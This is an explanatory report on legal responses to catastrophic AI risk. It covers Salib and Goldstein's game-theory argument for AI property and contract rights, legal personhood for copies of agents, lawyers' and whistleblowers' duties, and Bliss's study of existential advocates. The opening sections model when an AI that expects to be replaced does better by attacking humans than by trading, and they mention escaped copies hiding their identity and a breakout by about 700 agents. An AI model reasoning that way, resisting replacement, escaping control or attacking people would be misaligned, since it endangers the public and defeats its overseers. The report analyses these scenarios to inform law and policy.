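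Salib and Goldstein propose small, ordinary contracts between humans and AI systems. A peace treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Under a contract, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and if one side cheated, the other could sue. The AI would need the right to own property, or anyone could take its earnings. It would also need the right to sue people who deliberately damaged it.

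In their model, each honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3. With enforceable contracts, a side that cheats gets only 2, so it does better by being honest. The prize for winning a war is far larger, at 5,000, but a war happens once and the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
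| AI trades | AI 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The equilibrium changes because both sides now expect a long series of trades to be worth more than a surprise victory. If humans trade, the AI's best choice is to trade too. But if either side expects an attack, its best choice is still to attack first, so war remains a second equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein think trade is more likely because both sides gain so much more from it. They also want humans to grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

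The result depends heavily on how long both sides expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and write that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading will end for good, the expected value of all the trades is 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is again the better choice. With these payoffs, trading is better only if the chance is below 0.06%. The numbers are only illustrative, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to give up an immediate gain for the sake of later trades.

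The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it earned from earlier trades. If the attacker could keep those earnings, only future trades would give it a reason not to attack.

Humans must also still have something to sell to AIs. To show how they could, Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. A very capable AI that is short of chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, which humans also need to live, it does better by taking the energy than by trading.

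A right not to be switched off would be simpler to grant than contract rights, and people who worry that AI systems may suffer often propose such protections. Salib and Goldstein think it would do little for human safety. Any benefit to the AI would leave humans worse off, so the AI would have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right.

### Whether rights would arm a dangerous system

An AI that can own property can save money, buy computing power and become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this risk and would attach duties to the rights. The duties would bar an AI from improving its own abilities without human oversight, and from spending money on weapons or political influence. They might also require it to log how it uses computing power. Courts could enforce these duties because an AI with property has something to lose. Fines would depend on how much a violation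 had helped the AI escape control, even if it had hurt nobody yet. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction, since an AI can copy itself in moments.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights would reduce the danger on balance, because without rights a moderately powerful AI whose goals conflict with human goals would attack. That follows from their model, but developers might be able to contain such a system for years. Giving it property would then create a danger that containment had avoided. They would prefer to delay powerful agents until developers can make them reliably safe, but they propose rights because they doubt that a ban would work worldwide.

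The rights may also be hard to withdraw later. Proponents reply that people would unite to withdraw them after an AI did something frightening, but this helps only if the AI's attack fails.

### Which copy is responsible

About 700 agents, running on at least two models, took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the law had placed duties on agents, a court would have had to decide whether to count each agent as a wrongdoer, each model, or the whole group as one. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) note in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that nobody has resolved which systems, or which running instances of them, would qualify as legal persons.

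They distinguish natural persons, whom the law recognises because of what they are, from fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates. A legislature that wanted only to assign liability could create a fictional person and choose among several ways to define its boundaries.

| Who is responsible | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Retraining it can correct every new copy | A shutdown would stop thousands of copies that did nothing wrong |
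| The running copy | It performed the act | It may have finished within minutes, and an identical copy can replace it |
| A registered agent, with a name and money of its own | It lasts longer than any copy and can pay damages | An escaped copy may hide its registration |

The registered agent looks most practical because it would remain liable after the copy that caused the harm is gone, just as a company remains liable after the employee who caused the harm has left. Kolt and colleagues already suggest registering models and identifying particular systems. If a registered agent starts 50 copies of itself and one of them breaks into a server, the victim can sue the registered agent without finding out which copy did it, because all 50 use the same identifier. If the copy removed its identifier, the developer's logs might still show where it came from.

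Registration could also shield developers from liability. A company could give an agent $1,000, let it do dangerous work and tell the victims to sue the agent. The workshop report says that law-following AI is not meant to replace lawsuits against the people behind an agent, but it also describes a proposal to lower a developer's standard of care the more reasonably its AI had behaved. When creating registered agents, a legislature could prevent this abuse by keeping developers liable alongside their agents and requiring insurance.

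Sometimes nobody can find the person behind an escaped copy of an AI system. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem by hearing cases against objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). Alexander and colleagues explain that such a case lets a court decide what happens to property within its reach when the owner is absent or unknown, without making the wine a legal person. A court might use the same procedure to seize a server running an ownerless agent.

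## What lawyers in different posts can do

A judge can order the seizure of an ownerless server only after a government lawyer has found it, chosen a legal ground and asked for the order. The other legal tools also depend on particular lawyers' decisions, which require quite different skills.

### Writing and enforcing the rules

A *legislative drafter* decides which facts trigger a duty. The drafter has to imagine events that haven't happened and test the bill's wording against them. California's drafters apparently didn't do this for a breakout that injures nobody. A drafter also decides who bears the duty. According to Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024), Congress passed a law in December 2022 that requires federal agencies to assess and reduce "existential risk", defined as the potential for human extinction. Because the duty falls on agencies, companies had little reason to fight it,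 but it also doesn't make any developer change a model.

A *regulator* decides what to ask developers for and whether the answers are good enough. New York's new office for frontier developers first had to hire people who could do this. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that its first employee is Mark Gilman, formerly the chief lawyer and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells AI security and compliance software. Someone who has prepared filings for regulators should be good at noticing when a filing contains very little information. He will also need colleagues who can read test results, and the state has budgeted $10.4 million for staff and computer systems. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

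The *staff of a state attorney general* decide which records to demand, often before they know what happened. To choose well, they need to know what records an AI laboratory keeps. In June 2026 New York, Colorado and other states subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user data, the safety of minors and advertising, as The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* reports. A subpoena about catastrophic risk would cover different records, such as the logs of test networks and the alerts that nobody answered. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the states that wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach also told the company to stop that kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe, and to protect employees who reported harmful conduct.

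More of these jobs are opening up. New York is hiring lawyers for a unit that enforces AI laws, and thirteen states will have new attorneys general in January 2027, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

### Bringing and deciding cases

A *litigator* chooses the plaintiff, the court and the remedy. Climate cases show how much these choices matter. In 2020 an American appeals court dismissed a suit by 21 young people because the court could not remedy their injury. A year later Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law in a case brought partly by young people, citing a duty of care towards future generations. The German constitution helped those plaintiffs. Because of federal standing rules, an American litigator will usually do better with a plaintiff such as a company whose servers AI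 agents have entered.

But that company may want a quick, confidential settlement, while the litigator wants the evidence to become public. Under American professional rules, the client decides whether to settle. A litigator who cares mainly about the wider cause should therefore discuss this with the client before filing suit.

A *judge* in a federal case decides which experts a jury may hear. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have had to check whether an expert's method is reliable, for example by asking whether it can be tested and how often it is wrong. Estimates of the chance that a model escapes control will be hard to check this way. A judge can have the parties explain the science. In 2018 Judge William Alsup, hearing a suit by San Francisco and Oakland against oil companies, had both sides give him a tutorial on climate science in open court. He accepted the science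 but dismissed the suit three months later because he thought the other branches of government should handle the problem. An appeals court later set the dismissal aside on other grounds. Even a judge who understands AI could similarly conclude that Congress should deal with it.

### Company counsel and the duty to go to the board

*Company counsel*, a lawyer who advises a developer from inside, may learn of a danger before it hurts anyone. The lawyer then has to decide whether to treat it as one more legal problem or take it to the people who can stop it, which takes judgement and some courage. At General Motors, lawyers spent years settling claims over crashes in which airbags had failed to open. A faulty ignition switch could cut their power. The general counsel did not learn of the defect until 2014, according to an investigation the company commissioned. A compensation fund later accepted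 claims for 124 deaths.

Each American state sets its own professional rules for lawyers, and most adapt the Model Rules of the American Bar Association. Under Model Rule 1.13, the client is the company and not its executives. The lawyer must act if all of these are true:

- The lawyer knows that someone in the company is breaking the law, or a duty owed to the company, or intends to.
- The matter relates to the lawyer's work for the company.
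- The violation is likely to injure the company substantially.

The lawyer must then normally refer the matter to someone more senior and, if it is serious enough, to the board. If the board insists on a clear violation of the law, the lawyer may tell outsiders, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the company. The lawyer cannot use this exception just because the public is in danger.

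Model Rule 1.6(b)(1) allows a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The official comment gives the example of a client that has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a present and substantial risk that someone who drinks the water will become gravely ill, even if the illness would come much later.

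States differ on whether the lawyer may or must speak, and on whether someone has to be committing a crime.

| Rules | Disclosure to prevent death or serious injury | Does it require a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Rules | Allowed | No |
| California | Allowed | Yes |
| New York | Allowed | No |
| Illinois | Required | No |
| New Jersey | Required | No, but someone must be about to do something criminal, illegal or fraudulent |

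Several of the leading developers are based in California, where the confidentiality rule is narrow. It lets lawyers disclose a threat to life only if the threat involves a crime, a requirement the American Bar Association dropped from its own model rule in 2002. California's version of Rule 1.13 also requires lawyers to take concerns up to the board but does not let them report outside the company. The usual argument for such strictness is that executives who fear disclosure will stop confiding in their lawyers, who then can't talk them out of harmful plans, but that argument is weaker when thousands of lives are at stake.

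### A failed test before release

Suppose a large developer has promised in its published framework not to release a model that gives novices substantial help with making a pathogen. Three days before a release, an engineer tells company counsel that the model has failed the test for this. The head of product calls the result preliminary and wants to go ahead.

Counsel should first get the test report, ask whether anyone has repeated the test, and make sure nobody deletes anything. Counsel should also tell the engineer that counsel represents the company, because the engineer may need a separate lawyer.

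If the failure is real, the release would violate SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework. A public summary that left out the failure could also be misleading. The penalty of up to $1 million would not hurt a large company much, but lawsuits and the loss of customers could, so the release probably counts as likely to cause substantial injury to the company. Counsel must then raise the matter with someone senior to the head of product. With three days left, counsel could reasonably go to the general counsel and the board's safety committee on the same day.

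Suppose the board approves the release anyway. Under the Model Rules, counsel would have to decide whether a death is "reasonably certain". If the model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100, but there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies. Counsel could argue that this is what the official comment calls a "present and substantial threat", but the harm in the toxic-water example is far more likely. The rule therefore fits an agent that is already attacking hospitals better than a model that might help a terrorist.

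In California, counsel could disclose only if there were also a crime, and violating SB 53 carries only civil penalties. Counsel could keep pressing the board or resign, but could not tell the attorney general.

If the framework had promised only to "consider" the test result, the release might not break any law, and in that case Rule 1.13 would not require counsel to go to the board. Counsel could still do so, because another rule allows lawyers to give moral as well as legal advice. A vague framework therefore reduces both what the state can enforce and what the developer's own lawyer has to do.

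If the developer has sold shares to the public, a federal rule adds another duty. A lawyer who works on its securities filings and finds evidence of a serious violation of securities law must report it to the chief legal officer, and to the board if the officer's response is inadequate. The lawyer may then tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to investors. The rule would apply here if the company had told investors that it never releases a model that fails this test.

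A lawyer who takes concerns to the board can lose their job. Bio-Rad, a Californian maker of laboratory equipment, fired its general counsel, Sanford Wadler, in 2013 after he told a board committee that he suspected bribery in China. In 2017 a jury awarded him about $11 million, and an appeals court later upheld roughly $8 million of it.

### How privilege helps a safety review, and how it can hide one

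Attorney–client privilege keeps confidential communications out of court if their purpose is to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers in an internal investigation. The Court reasoned that lawyers can't advise a company well if employees are afraid to talk to them. After an AI breakout, an engineer may be more willing to tell counsel "I saw the alert and ignored it" than to write that in an ordinary email, and the company can then fix its procedures.

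Privilege covers the conversation but not the facts discussed in it, so the state can still obtain the logs, and a lawyer can still ask the engineer under oath whether he saw the alert. A company can't protect a test report by copying it to a lawyer. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a large data breach, although lawyers had commissioned it. The court found that the bank would have needed much the same report for ordinary business reasons. A developer needs to know why its model failed a test whether or not anyone sues, so courts may well treat most safety reviews the same way.

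Companies have also abused privilege. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that American tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. She wrote that their lawyers had told scientists what research to do and had used baseless claims of privilege to conceal documents. An AI developer could try something similar by routing every worrying test through its legal department. A court could reject a privilege claim, but perhaps only years later, and outsiders may never learn that the documents exist.

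Sharing a privileged review with outsiders usually ends the privilege, so counsel are wary of letting a regulator or an embedded evaluator read the frankest documents. Congress lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A drafter could copy that rule for frontier developers and state in the same clause that test results and logs are never privileged.

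### Employees who report danger

The engineer in the example may have more freedom to report than counsel. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the statute. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons independent of the report.

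Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. The quarterly updates make it hard for a board to claim later that it wasn't warned.

The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who discovers that the company has hidden a failed test is probably not covered. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report a breach of law, but much dangerous conduct is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024, when hardly any rules covered the risks that worried them.

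| | SB 53 | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | New York Labor Law § 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
| What they may report | Danger from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Security flaws; breaches of federal law; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
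| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | Federal officials, Congress, or people in the company who can act | Supervisors and public bodies |
| Main remedies | Injunction and lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages |

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect the salesperson and prevent companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. The New York law already protects people at any AI company in the state, but they must normally try to tell their employer first.

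*Confidentiality agreements.* Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. SB 53 now prohibits agreements that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The statute does not protect reports to journalists, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes it as letting employees speak publicly. An SEC rule also bans agreements that stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law.

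Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. An employee who published the details of a security flaw, or a model's best answers about pathogens, could cause the harm that the report was meant to prevent. Reporting to officials avoids most of this risk, provided the officials can keep secrets. Mondaq advises counsel to make sure existing employee agreements do not restrict safety reports, and to work out which employees are covered.

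*New York's call for reports.* On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can use a secure website and remain anonymous (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so James also named laws she could already use, including the state's data-security statute and the civil part of the federal hacking law. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* advises companies to consider an internal review before a complaint arrives. If they do, the call may do some good even where nobody complains.

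Protection from dismissal doesn't make reporting attractive, because the employee may still struggle to find another job in a small industry. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay, according to the Associated Press article *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). The SEC already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million in securities cases. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from the largest single penalty under SB 53, probably less than a senior engineer would lose by leaving a leading developer.

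### Outside researchers

People who don't work for a developer also find dangerous flaws in its models, but they may break its terms of use by looking for them. A researcher who tries to make a model explain how to build a weapon behaves just like a criminal who wants the answer. The developer might close the researcher's account or sue.

Researchers have only patchy legal protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring federal hacking charges for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't bind states or private companies, and a future attorney general can change it. In 2024 federal copyright officials refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because they thought the researchers' difficulties had other causes, such as companies closing their accounts.

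In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT asked AI developers for a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They also asked developers to promise to stop closing these people's accounts for such testing. The second promise matters as much in practice, because a researcher without an account can't test the company's models.

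A statute could make both promises permanent. Its drafter would have to decide which researchers qualify and what they must do, such as giving the developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it and never publishing a working recipe for a weapon. For tests of biological danger, the law could require an independent body to approve researchers beforehand, because developers might reject their critics if the choice were theirs. The safe harbor should not cover entry into other people's computers, because a developer could then describe the next breakout as research.

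### Scholars and the start of the field

A *legal scholar's* main decision is which question to work on, and choosing one that matters in this field takes technical knowledge. Students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded the Legal Priorities Project in 2020, a nonprofit that is now the Institute for Law & AI. Bliss describes it as the only legal organisation in the world focused on existential risk at the time of his study.

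In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and began a list of open research questions. Arbel and colleagues, who published the list, argue that lawyers already know a version of the central technical problem. Getting an AI model to act as its developer intends is similar to getting managers to act in the interests of shareholders who cannot watch them. The comparison is useful, but the threats of dismissal and prison that managers fear may not deter a model. The group also announced a Center for Law & AI Risk, where scholars could discuss drafts.

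University courses followed. Open Casebook's *A template syllabus* offers law teachers a 16-week course they can adapt freely. Students choose an AI risk, write a memo to an official who could reduce it, and then pitch the idea in ten minutes. This is good practice for several of the posts above, though the syllabus describes the course as non-technical.

### Bliss's study of "existential advocates"

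John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, wanted to know how lawyers work for people who do not exist yet. He observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project over five months in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed 53 people from the project and other organisations. He calls the lawyers and other campaigners he studied "existential advocates".

His main finding is that they choose their work by an unusual method, which he calls the "priorities methodology". These advocates start by asking where they could do the most good, whereas lawyers who work for social change usually start with a cause or community they care about. The advocates compare problems by their size, how much attention they already receive and how easily anyone could make progress. They then work backwards from the goal to the next step, and ask what would happen if they did nothing. The project first focused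 on engineered pandemics because AI seemed harder to influence through law, and moved to AI when legislators became interested in it. It also hired a litigation team, which later shifted towards advising on legislation.

The approach has drawbacks. Constant reassessment sometimes slowed decisions, and policymakers reacted badly to the advocates' habit of stressing uncertainty. The advocates also distrusted the strong emotions and group loyalty that help to build mass movements. Bliss points out that research on other campaigns generally supports combining legal work with a broad movement.

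Critics object that concern about human extinction draws attention and money away from people suffering injustice now, and suits the billionaires who pay for it. Bliss thinks much of this criticism rests on a shallow view of the community. He heard participants worry about what else their money could do, since $5,000 might save a child's life. They also argued that a catastrophe would hurt poor people most. But he accepts that the group was disproportionately white, male and educated at elite universities, and that this may make it less aware of present suffering. Participants told him that some diplomats from poorer countries resisted their proposals for much the same reason as the critics.

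Bliss became an active participant among the advocates he studied, agrees that existential risk matters, and let them comment on a draft. He discloses all of this, but it probably makes his account more favorable. He also studied how the advocates think, so his interviews can't establish whether their work has taken help away from anyone. Legal work on catastrophic risk conflicts less with helping people now than the critics suggest, because a whistleblower law or a duty to report incidents also helps people whom AI harms today. The conflict is greater for a lawyer with one free year, who can't spend it both on a frontier safety bill and on defending tenants from eviction.
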